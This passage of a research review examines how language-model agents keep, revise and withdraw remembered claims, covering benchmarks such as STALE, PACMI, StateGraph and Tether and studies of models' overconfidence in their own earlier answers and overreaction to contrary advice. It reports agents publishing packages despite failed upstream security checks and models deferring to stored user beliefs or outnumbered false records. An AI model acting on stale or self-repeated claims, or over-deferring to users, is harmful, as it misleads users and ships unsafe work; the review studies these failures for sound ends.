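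After repair, 98 to 100 percent of the remaining errors were solutions that broke a consistent ledger, so checking the ledger's own consistency is not enough. GPT-OSS 120B solved 93 percent of first turns and 40 percent of tenth turns, and a check of the ledger alone would have caught almost none of those failures. The result doesn't show that contradictions are rare in ordinary use, because the puzzles contained none and one could enter the ledger only through a mistake in recording the constraints.

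These errors were also hard to repair. When a solution violated constraints in the ledger, Qwen3 8B corrected it only 4 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 33 percent. Kawada proposes telling the model exactly which constraints its solution violates. Finding these violations is much easier than finding contradictions within the ledger, because a complete schedule shows whether Bob is on Tuesday and the software can test each constraint separately. A ledger of 1,000 entries needs 1,000 checks, instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair.

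## Withdrawing conclusions whose grounds have failed

Suppose the programmer confirms that the library is unsafe for concurrent use, and the software marks Monday's claim as withdrawn. Entry 2, Tuesday's recommendation that all worker threads share one copy, stays active. It never mentions safety, so its wording doesn't contradict the correction. If the programmer asks the following week for help adding more threads, the software may retrieve the recommendation without the correction, and the model may extend a design that was justified only by the withdrawn claim.

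*Keep Your Receipts* (2026) tested corrections to a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts) that agents had built from documents. After a source was retracted, deleting the facts extracted directly from it cut the share of contaminated queries only from 32.2 to 28.0 percent. Most of the contamination was in links and summaries that the agents had derived from those facts.

### Whether models notice the change

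In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice for themselves that a memory no longer holds. Each of the 400 scenarios contains an early conversation that supports a belief about the user and a later one that undermines that belief without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day asks for gear, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers placed both among unrelated conversations, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

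In some scenarios, both conversations are about the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the others, called propagated conflicts, a change in one fact undermines a different one. The broken leg case and the effect of Friday's correction on Tuesday's design are both propagated conflicts.

Chao and colleagues used three prompts for each scenario. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second was a request based on the outdated belief, such as one for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan for the week, which the model could answer well only if it took the injury into account.

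| System | Propagated: direct question | Propagated: false assumption | Propagated: ordinary request | All scenarios and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

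Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but went along with the same belief when the user assumed it was true. For example, a programmer might write "since the library is thread-safe, add ten more workers" when the library is no longer thread-safe.

LightMem, an existing memory system, usually found the new information but didn't act on it. Its search returned the later conversation for 77.5 percent of the questions with a false assumption, and the model still answered 99 percent of those wrongly. The failure began when LightMem stored the new information. The old memory was available to it then in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those old memories for an update.

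Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, which judges whether older entries still hold in a separate step. When a conversation ends, a model searches the parts of the record that the new information concerns or could affect, and marks each older entry there as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. The gain was smallest on ordinary requests, so the model did not always use the corrected record when it made a plan. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) addresses this with software that lists the premises of a drafted answer and tests each against the facts that have changed.

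Some of STALE's labels are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds in their boot a bark scorpion driven indoors by dry heat. Under the benchmark's label, the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on a trip. A model would be sensible to ask before changing the record.

### PACMI's cascade

CUPMem has to infer which entries a change might affect. PACMI (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows recorded dependencies instead. It stores memories in a graph where a "supports" edge leads from a memory to a claim that depends on it, and a "used by" edge leads from a claim to a decision based on it.

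In the library example, Monday's claim supports the claim that threads can share one copy, and Tuesday's design uses that second claim. PACMI would handle Friday's bug report as follows:

1. The software adds the report to the graph as new evidence.
2. It ranks the older memories by closeness of meaning, shared words and whether they concern the same property, and keeps up to six candidates.
3. A language model labels the relation between the report and each candidate as a duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible statement about another time, or unrelated. Fixed rules then correct some of these labels.
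4. If the model labels the report an update of Monday's claim, the software marks that claim as superseded. It leaves any candidate that depends on another memory for the next step.
5. It follows the edges outward. The claim about sharing becomes "needs verification" because a "supports" edge leads to it, and the design becomes "historical only" because a "used by" edge leads to it.
6. When the programmer asks about the present, the software ranks active memories higher and superseded ones lower, and gives the model the top five with their labels.
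7. A model also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If it does, the software adds the old and current facts to the prompt.

PACMI never deletes or rewrites the old text, so it can still answer questions about the past. It answered all such questions correctly, while a comparison system that overwrote memories answered 42 percent correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 cases. It made 3 errors, and the best comparison system made 29. Most of this advantage came from step 7, the check for outdated assumptions, without which PACMI made 50 errors. Without the cascade in step 5, it made 11, and the difference from 3 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.057$). The cases were too small for the cascade to help much. Each had six old memories, and the new evidence was among the five items shown to the model 98.7 percent of the time, so the model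 could often infer the consequences without the cascade.

The main limitation is that annotators supplied the dependency edges. PACMI found every affected memory, but each case had the same chain of two edges, so this result mostly confirms that the software follows edges correctly. The test also contained no conclusion that should have survived when one of its supports failed. Under PACMI's rules, such a conclusion would still lose its active status. In the truth maintenance example, Doyle's system kept the belief that the service can start in under a second because a separate test supported it.

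### Checking for other support

StateGraph adds the missing check and also tries to find the dependencies itself. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as PACMI, describes the system. The software picks out pairs of memories that might be connected, for example because they concern the same task or because the user wrote "since" or "that way". A model then judges whether the later memory in each pair would still hold if the earlier one were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same.

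A memory depends strictly on another if it would fail were the other withdrawn. The dependency is weak if the memory would become uncertain or would survive on other evidence. If the memory would be unaffected, the two are merely related and the software records no dependency. This test is useful because topic is a poor guide to dependency. Two facts about the same meeting may be independent, and a plan to hold a review at 3 pm may depend on a flight that shares no words with it.

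When memory $s_i$ later fails, StateGraph withdraws a dependent memory $s_j$ only if

$$s_i \rightarrow s_j \text{ is strict} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{AltSupport}(s_j) = \varnothing,$$

which means that no other current evidence supports $s_j$. The software ignores evidence that itself relies on $s_i$ or on $s_j$. If the dependency was weak and no other support remains, it marks $s_j$ as uncertain.

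Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote, including 17 designed to lead a system to withdraw too many conclusions. The F1 column shows how accurately each version picked the conclusions to withdraw.

| Version | F1 | Valid memories wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 79.5 | 5.2% |
| Without the "would it still hold?" test | 65.9 | 19.0% |
| Without the check for other support | 68.2 | 21.0% |
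| Marking every dependent memory it reaches as outdated | 62.8 | 25.0% |
| Without following dependencies | 45.6 | 7.0% |
| CUPMem, reimplemented | 64.3 | 10.6% |

StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grew from 7 points for conclusions one step from the change to 26 points for those three or more steps away. This is early evidence, since there were only 10 to 15 cases at each distance. The same model proposed the dependencies, tested them and looked for other support, so one mistake could go unnoticed at all three stages.

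A check for other support can also accept support that isn't independent. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a check that keeps a derived memory if it can be traced to a user's message or an unaffected tool result. If the programmer had merely repeated the model's claim on Tuesday, such a check could keep the design because of that message, even after the claim had failed.

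### Tying a verdict to its conditions

Agents often store the result of a check so that they don't have to repeat it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when something the result depends on fails. In one simulated history, a software library called grouse passes a security check. Grouse uses a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, asks the agent to publish grouse. The memory contains a true record that grouse passed, but neither that record nor the request mentions the key.

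An object version $v$ passes only if its own check succeeds and everything it rests on passes too:

$$\mathrm{pass}(v) = \mathrm{own}(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u \,:\, v \text{ rests on } u} \mathrm{pass}(u)$$

When the Tether system stores a verdict, it also records the exact versions of the items the verdict depends on, because that information is usually available then. Before showing the agent a stored pass, it traces these dependencies through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees "not established" instead of "passed" and has to check again.

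The researchers compared memory systems on 2,903 objects that a user asked an agent to publish. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna.

| Memory | Published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without dependencies | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Separate facts, with all passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
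| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With separate facts, the agent had little chance of noticing the problem. It published 645 of 657 affected objects when it relied on memory alone and its context contained nothing about the failed object. When the model that wrote the memory and the agent that read it both had access to the entire store, the agent still published 25 percent of affected objects.

Tether's safety depends on complete links. When the user described the dependencies two sessions after the check, Tether recorded 66 percent of them and the agent published 22 percent of the affected objects. Across all the timings in that experiment, the agent published 1 of the 370 affected objects with a complete chain of links and 40 of the 81 with a missing link.

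In the library example, this approach would tie Tuesday's design to Monday's claim about a particular version. A new release on Thursday would cause the design to be withdrawn until somebody checked it, even if the release only corrected a spelling mistake.

### Withdrawing too little and too much

Both kinds of error have a cost. If a ledger misses a retraction, the model goes on using a conclusion that has lost its support. If it withdraws too much, the model loses sound conclusions and has to establish them again. Suppose $p$ is the probability that a conclusion is wrong, $a$ is the cost of wrongly keeping it, and $b$ is the cost of wrongly withdrawing it. Withdrawal is cheaper on average when

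$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If publishing a compromised package is 99 times as bad as running an unnecessary check, the software should withdraw a verdict once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 percent. Asking for a new check does less harm than discarding the conclusion, so it lowers $b$ and justifies withdrawal more often.

An overall accuracy score can hide these errors. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. In a test built around conflicting information, an agent running on Qwen3.5 122B answered 96.4 percent of questions correctly when it returned with an empty memory, even though it had kept none of the valid information. Their method, also called TRACE, checks each saved item against what has changed. It scored 94.3 percent, but it kept 96 percent of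 the valid information and rejected 99 percent of the invalid.

CUPMem scored 80.6 percent on a subset of STALE's propagated conflicts, compared with 58.9 percent for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. On a benchmark where updates explicitly replaced old facts, TRACE brought no consistent gain.

Withdrawing a conclusion is different from accepting its opposite, as in Doyle's system. *REMM* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has placed an object in a bowl and then learns that the object is no longer there. The robot should stop believing that the object is wherever the bowl is, but it still doesn't know where the object went. Similarly, sharing the library could still be safe after Friday's correction if the programmer has put a lock around it.

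Changing the ledger also doesn't undo what people or agents have already done. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that withdraws dependent beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and calls for undoing reversible actions. If an agent has already paid a refund because of a false belief, the system can only flag the payment. Likewise, if Tuesday's design is already running, somebody has to change the code.

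### Checking a revision before accepting it

A revision can make a ledger worse even when each change looks consistent. Suppose the ledger wrongly lists a library as thread-safe but correctly gives each thread its own copy. A model might resolve the mismatch by switching the design to a shared copy. The design would then agree with the thread-safety entry, but the ledger would contain two errors instead of one.

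Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. They wrote six workspaces, each with four linked projects, and changed the source material twice. Two models, DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, proposed updates. The researchers then replayed all 244 proposals under four rules for accepting them. The table gives the mean loss, where loss is the share of items that disagreed with the current sources afterwards.

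| Rule | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.140 | 0.013 |
| Accept a proposal only if every item in it passes | 0.137 | 0.026 |
| Check each item against the current values it directly depends on | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| Accept an item only if it and everything beneath it pass | 0.121 | 0.018 |

When every proposal was accepted, 13 of DeepSeek's 130 introduced new errors. Checking everything each item depended on prevented all of these errors. None of GLM's 114 proposals introduced a new error, and the check blocked some of its correct updates because the items they depended on were still out of date. Dependency checks therefore help most with a model that often damages correct entries, and can slow down one that rarely does.

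The replay also gave the checks a complete list of dependencies, whereas some of the two models' proposals were based on lists that DeepSeek had compiled, which contained 414 of the 426 dependencies needed. The 12 missing dependencies were all in one workspace, where their absence kept the first round of edits from reaching two outdated items.

### Can a model supply its own reasons?

Outside a test, a language model will usually have to identify which conclusions rest on which grounds. How well it does this depends heavily on how explicitly the text states those connections.

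| How the dependency appeared | Share found |
|---|---|
| In the same message as the request for a check (Tether) | 99.8% |
| In written project workspaces (Lin and colleagues) | 97% |
| In an earlier session than the check (Tether) | 84% |
| In a later session than the check (Tether) | 66% |
| Implied by the conversation (StateGraph) | At most 62.5% |

The tests used different models and materials, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even people find some of these judgements hard. Two annotators who labelled the types of dependency in StateGraph's cases agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

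The reasons a model states may also not be the ones that produced its answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that agents keep no reliable record of how evidence led to their beliefs, and that explanations produced afterwards only approximate the reasons. None of the experiments in this section directly tests whether stated reasons produced the answer, because they score dependencies against the facts of a case or annotators' labels without examining what influenced the model.

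For many ledger entries, that may be enough. If the shared design is sound only when the library is safe, the ledger should withdraw the design once the library proves unsafe, whatever led the model to recommend it. A programmer can check that dependency without knowing how the model works internally.

What actually influenced the model matters when its judgement is the only evidence for a claim. Suppose the model called the library safe because it had read an outdated README, but gave the library's general reputation as its reason. If the programmer later corrects the README, nothing in the ledger connects the correction to the claim. The software could instead record everything the model read, but *MemShift* (2026) warns that such a log only approximates what a memory depends on. The log would list many documents that made no difference, and treating them all as reasons would cause needless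 withdrawals. A better test might be to remove one document at a time and ask the question again, often enough to rule out chance, though this would take a lot of computation.

No log can cover what a model learned in training. If Monday's claim came from training, the log links it to no document whose correction could trigger a withdrawal, so only direct evidence about the library can show that the claim should be withdrawn.

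## What a model does when shown its own earlier answer

A model told on Friday, "You said on Monday that the library is safe," may repeat the claim because it has good information about the library, or only because the claim appears to be its own. To tell these two causes apart, researchers have to ask the same question with and without the earlier answer in the context.

### The answer shown or replaced by "xx"

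Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, 2025) compared how a model responds to advice when its earlier answer is visible and when it is hidden. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They first asked the model a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They then gave it the same question again, followed by its reply and some advice. The reply either showed the model's original answer or hid it by reading "My answer is xx".

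The researchers invented an adviser, presented it to Gemma as another language model, and chose its answers to fit each condition. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was also "xx". The experiment had 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each.

They didn't ask Gemma how confident it was. They calculated its confidence from the scores $x_i$ that it assigned to the options before printing one:

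$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 3.3$$

Dividing by $\tau$ makes the probabilities less extreme, so that they better match how often the model is right. If one option scores 3.3 higher than the other, the adjustment lowers the confidence from 0.96 to 0.73. With this method, the researchers could measure Gemma's initial confidence and then remove its answer, so that neither remained in the context, whereas a human participant would remember both.

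In the table, the confidence error is the average gap between Gemma's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence that its initial estimate and the advice would justify. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Advice | Answers changed, first answer hidden | Answers changed, first answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
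| Agrees | Near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| All conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

The first row shows the clearest test, because the second message contained no new information about the city. Gemma still changed about 12 percent of its answers when they were hidden, because of random sampling and sensitivity to the prompt's wording. It changed none when its answers were visible, and its confidence ended up 0.21 too high. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who also tend to favor an option more once they have chosen it.

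The extra confidence had no basis, since Gemma's first answer came from the same knowledge it could use the second time. A ledger entry can be better evidence. If the model read the library's documentation on Monday and doesn't have it on Friday, Monday's answer may preserve information from it. The model can only judge this if the entry records what the answer was based on.

### What the controls rule out

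To test whether the model simply repeats the visible answer without reconsidering the question, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 percent of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8 percent of its own, so it must have processed the question again. It still kept about a quarter of the planted errors on a very easy task, although in some of those trials the advice supported the error. A false ledger entry about an obscure library would probably go uncorrected more often.

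Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge from training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and listed 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. Gemma changed its answer 33.2 percent of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was visible. This bias toward keeping a visible answer was about as large as before.

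The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 31.3 percent of hidden answers and 33.2 percent of visible ones. Seeing an answer therefore doesn't cause the bias by itself, and Gemma apparently has to treat the answer as its own. But this prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The main prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

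Numbers can influence a model even when nobody has proposed them as answers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put an irrelevant number before each question, in a sentence about a slot machine. For a question whose correct answer was 27 days, the number was 15 or 49. High numbers raised the average estimate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 20 percent of the range of options, and low numbers reduced it by 14 percent. The effect on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was much smaller, at 2 and 6 percent. A figure in a ledger entry may therefore still influence a model when the entry is attributed to someone else.

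### Overreaction to contrary advice

Kumaran and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a model chooses option b with confidence $p = 0.8$, and an adviser with accuracy $q = 0.7$ chooses option a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.3. If a is correct, the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.7. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence the model should have in b:

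$$P(b \mid \text{advice } a) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

In this example, the model should lose 0.17 in confidence and keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. A drop that large would leave the model here with a confidence of about 0.37, and it would switch answers. The effect of agreeing advice was closer to correct, at 1.10 times the right amount.

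The formula gives a result below one half exactly when $p < q$, so a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the advice should have no effect. Gemma usually followed it anyway, unless its own confidence was above 0.77.

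When Gemma could see its first answer, its confidence after contrary advice was closer to correct, but only because the upward bias from seeing the answer partly offset its overreaction to the advice. After subtracting that upward bias, the researchers found that the advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its earlier answers when they were hidden and 0.7 percent when they were visible. Under contrary advice, it changed 87.9 percent of hidden answers and 83.8 percent of visible ones, so a ledger entry might have kept it consistent until a user objected, and then made almost no difference. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showing the answer reduced changes under contrary advice from 81.8 to 36.2 percent.

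The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But general deference would not explain why Gemma overreacted to disagreement and not to agreement.

### Evidence from newer models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in that answer. GPT-5.2's confidence was 8 to 22 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as its own reply, depending on how they measured confidence. For six open models, the average difference was 16 to 27 points.

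The experiment tested all four options this way, so the models had not chosen most of the answers they were judging. The confidence ratings for the four options should have added up to 100 percent, since only one could be correct. For the open models, the totals were 198 to 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135 to 243 percent when they came from the user. This suggests that a false entry written in the model's name could gain the same unearned confidence as a real one. The wording may also have contributed to the difference, because one version asked about "your answer" when it appeared as the model's own and "the answer" when it came from the user.

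In longer conversations, models can hold on to earlier reasoning as well as earlier answers. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "contextual inertia" as a model's tendency to keep following its earlier reasoning after the user has added or corrected information. In one example, a user in a hurry changes the budget for a trip, and the model sticks with its ride-hailing plan and suggests spending time looking for a carpool.

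Researchers tested small open models on problems that the user revealed or corrected over several messages. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, traced 70 to 90 percent of wrong final answers to the model's earlier replies. But final answers resembled the preceding replies about as closely when they were wrong as when they were right. The 70 to 90 percent figure also doesn't apply to errors in general, because the researchers only included problems that the model could usually solve when given all the information at once.

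Chen and colleagues reduced the inertia through training. Alongside a reward for correct answers, they rewarded a final answer $m$ according to how likely the original model would have been to write it after reading all the correct information in a single message, $i^{\text{full}}$:

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/|m|}$$

On maths problems revealed in stages, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to 90 percent. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised it to 84 percent.

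Real conversations contain similar errors. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had another model check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had generated for conversations with real users. It found that 14.3 percent carried over an error or an outdated assumption from earlier replies. In a separate example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting that only suited the first method, which introduced a bug.

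When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 of the errors they retested disappeared, so context length alone doesn't explain them. The test can't show much more, because unrelated text contains no old assumption for the model to carry over. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, or better, which is encouraging for ledgers made of short entries.

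Part of this behavior may be imitation rather than attachment to a choice. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents that explored a maze poorly when their context began with examples of bad moves. It argues that models treat their earlier actions as examples to follow, whether those actions were good or bad.

At least one newer result does not fit the finding that models overreact to contrary information. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence weakens it. GPT-5-mini recognised when this happened in 95.4 percent of cases but gave the correct revised answer in only 20.3 percent. The results may differ because Kumaran and colleagues' adviser named the alternative answer, whereas the model in *DERELAB* had to work out the consequence of the evidence itself. If so, a warning that Monday's claim has lost its support may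 have little effect unless it also identifies which conclusion no longer follows.

### Stored preferences against current evidence

A ledger can also make a model give too much weight to what the user once said. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disregard a stored belief or preference when it should not affect the answer. For example, a model asked which of two laptops has better specifications should ignore which one the user prefers.

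The benchmark has five tasks. Models must answer factual questions despite irrelevant memories, avoid applying a preference outside its scope, follow evidence that conflicts with a memory, choose the current version of a changed preference, and use valid preferences to personalise advice. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on three of them.

| Memory | Factual questions | Evidence against memory | Changed preferences |
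|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | – | – |
| Full conversation | 61.7% | 59.7% | 77.7% |
| A-Mem | 61.1% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Mem0 | 63.4% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SuperMemory | 59.3% | 0.7% | 73.4% |

Every form of memory lowered accuracy on factual questions. On questions where evidence conflicted with a memory, results differed widely between systems, but not all the failures came from trusting the user too much. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, SuperMemory failed to retrieve the necessary evidence and gave a wrong answer in 97 percent of cases. A-Mem always retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting memory for Qwen3 8B, but the model answered only 26 percent of questions correctly.

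Showing old and new entries together also caused errors. With Mem0, Qwen3 8B correctly answered 53 percent of questions about changed preferences when shown only the new preference, and 26 percent when shown both. For questions about the present, then, the software should usually leave out entries known to be outdated.

Telling DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its score on conflicts with evidence by 31.6 points when it had the full conversation, but lowered scores for personalised advice by 13 to 21 points across the memory systems tested. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points, so it is a poor way to get a model to reconsider a remembered claim.

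### Ways of presenting an entry

A program could present Monday's claim about the library in several ways:

| Method | What the model reads on Friday |
|---|---|
| As its own answer | "You said on Monday that the library is safe." |
| As a record | "An earlier session recorded that the library is safe. Nobody has checked this." |
| With its reason | "An earlier session called the library safe because the version 2 README said so." |
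| With its confidence | "An earlier session called the library safe, with 75 percent confidence." |
| After a fresh answer | Nothing at first, then a warning if the new answer conflicts with the entry |

The best method depends on what the entry is for. If the model has chosen a secret number or promised not to change a program's interface, the software should show the model the entry before it acts. The model has to keep that choice or promise, so a new answer produced without the entry would be useless.

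For a factual claim, it is usually better to get a fresh answer first, because agreement then provides some evidence. Suppose two independent sessions each have an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. When they agree, the answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

If the second session reads the first answer and always repeats it, the two agree every time, but the answer is correct only 80 percent of the time. Two sessions of the same model also share misconceptions, so a fresh answer would help less than calculated here.

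The software may still give the model other relevant facts before asking for a fresh answer. BeliefBank's feedback step improved accuracy by showing the model its earlier answers to related questions. But if one of those answers strongly implies the answer to the new question, the fresh answer is no longer independent of the earlier ones.

Simply warning the model that its fresh answer conflicts with the ledger entry could trigger both biases. The model may defend the answer it has just given, or give in too easily because the entry contradicts it. A fairer comparison would present both claims in a new context, with the date and evidence for each but without saying which model or session made them, and would vary their order. None of these experiments tested that complete procedure.

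Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This could work for a single check, but a ledger should not store the answer that way. Doing so would give the claim a false source, and results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that models can also give too much weight to a user's beliefs. The wording "an earlier session recorded" is more accurate, though the model may still recognise that session as its own.

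Reasons are more useful than a confidence figure alone because the model or the software can check them. For example, if the reason for a claim is the version 2 README, it no longer settles the question once version 3 has replaced version 2. A confidence figure might help the model weigh a claim, but the software should measure it before showing the model its earlier answer. Otherwise, the figure may rise just because the model has seen the entry again, and saving the higher figure would make the claim look better supported without any new evidence.

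Getting a fresh answer takes at least one more call to the model, and random variation will cause some unnecessary warnings. This may not be worthwhile for a minor preference, but it is for a claim that could lead every worker thread to share an unsafe library.

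## How errors persist in a record the model writes for itself

A ledger can turn one wrong answer into many entries. Suppose the model claims on Monday that the library is safe for concurrent use. On Tuesday the software shows the model this claim, the model repeats it, and the software saves the repetition as a new entry. If this happens every day, by Thursday the ledger has four matching entries that all come from one guess, and a bug report that arrives on Friday is outnumbered four to one.

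Choice-supportive bias makes such repetition more likely. LEDGER avoids the problem by never accepting the model's own claims as current values, but a ledger of the model's commitments has to record those claims.

### One new entry per answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a simple version of this loop. They invented a company, gave it a financial figure such as 68.91 million, and wrote ten records of that figure. In most runs, nine of the ten records had one digit wrong. At each step, the software gave the model eight randomly chosen records, asked it for the figure, and stored its answer as a new record. It did this 150 times without deleting any records.

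Let $f$ be the share of false records in a store of $n$ records, and let $g(f)$ be the probability that the model's next answer is false. The store has $fn$ false records before the answer and, on average, $fn + g(f)$ after it, so the expected change in the false share is

$$\frac{fn + g(f)}{n+1} - f = \frac{g(f) - f}{n+1}.$$

The false share tends to rise when the model gives false answers more often than false records already occur in the store.

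Take a model that reads five records and repeats whatever most of them say. If each record is false with probability 0.6, the majority is false with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.683.$$

When each record is false with probability 0.6, the majority is false with probability 0.683, so the store tends to become more false. If the probability for each record is 0.4, the majority is false with probability only 0.317, and the store tends to become more accurate. Each step is small, with a store of 60 false records out of 100 moving on average to 60.08 percent false, but repeated steps tend to move the store further from an even mix.

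Real models don't take a simple majority vote. Chen and colleagues measured how often each of five open models gave a false answer after reading a given number of false records:

| Model | 4 of 8 false | 6 of 8 false | 7 of 8 false | 8 of 8 false | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
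| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma could pick out the correct figure when only two of the eight records contained it, but almost never when only one did.

The same reasoning shows when a rare error will spread. If false records are rare, a sample of $k$ records contains one with probability of about $kf$. Suppose the model copies a lone false record with probability $c$. Its next answer is then false with probability of about $kfc$, which is greater than $f$ when

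$$c > \frac{1}{k}.$$

The threshold is 12.5 percent with eight entries and would be 5 percent with twenty, so showing the model more entries could help a rare error spread unless the model also becomes less likely to copy it.

Chen and colleagues checked this threshold on 36 questions about real capital cities, starting with one false record in ten. The threshold gave the correct direction of change in 353 of 360 runs, but the copying rates came from those same runs, so this result is closer to a description than a forecast.

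### Why stores end up mostly true or mostly false

In one experiment with invented companies, 220 runs began with nine false records out of ten. Of these, 173 ended with more than 51 percent of their records false, 39 with less than 31 percent, and only 8 in between. The average at the end was 79 percent, but only 8 percent of runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

Two runs with Gemma ended very differently, although seven of the first eight records it read in each were false. The store ended 7 percent false in the run where Gemma gave the correct figure and 99 percent false in the run where it gave the false one. No store could reach 100 percent because the one original true record always remained among the 160.

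Chen and colleagues tested whether having only two main answers was enough to cause this split by replacing the model with a biased coin that ignored the records. When the coin had a 30 percent chance of giving a false answer, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range. The split therefore depends on the model copying false records more often as it reads more of them.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction the false share had moved after two steps predicted how the run would end. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. Each new record counts for less as the store grows, but until step 49 that limit alone would still have let a run reach either extreme.

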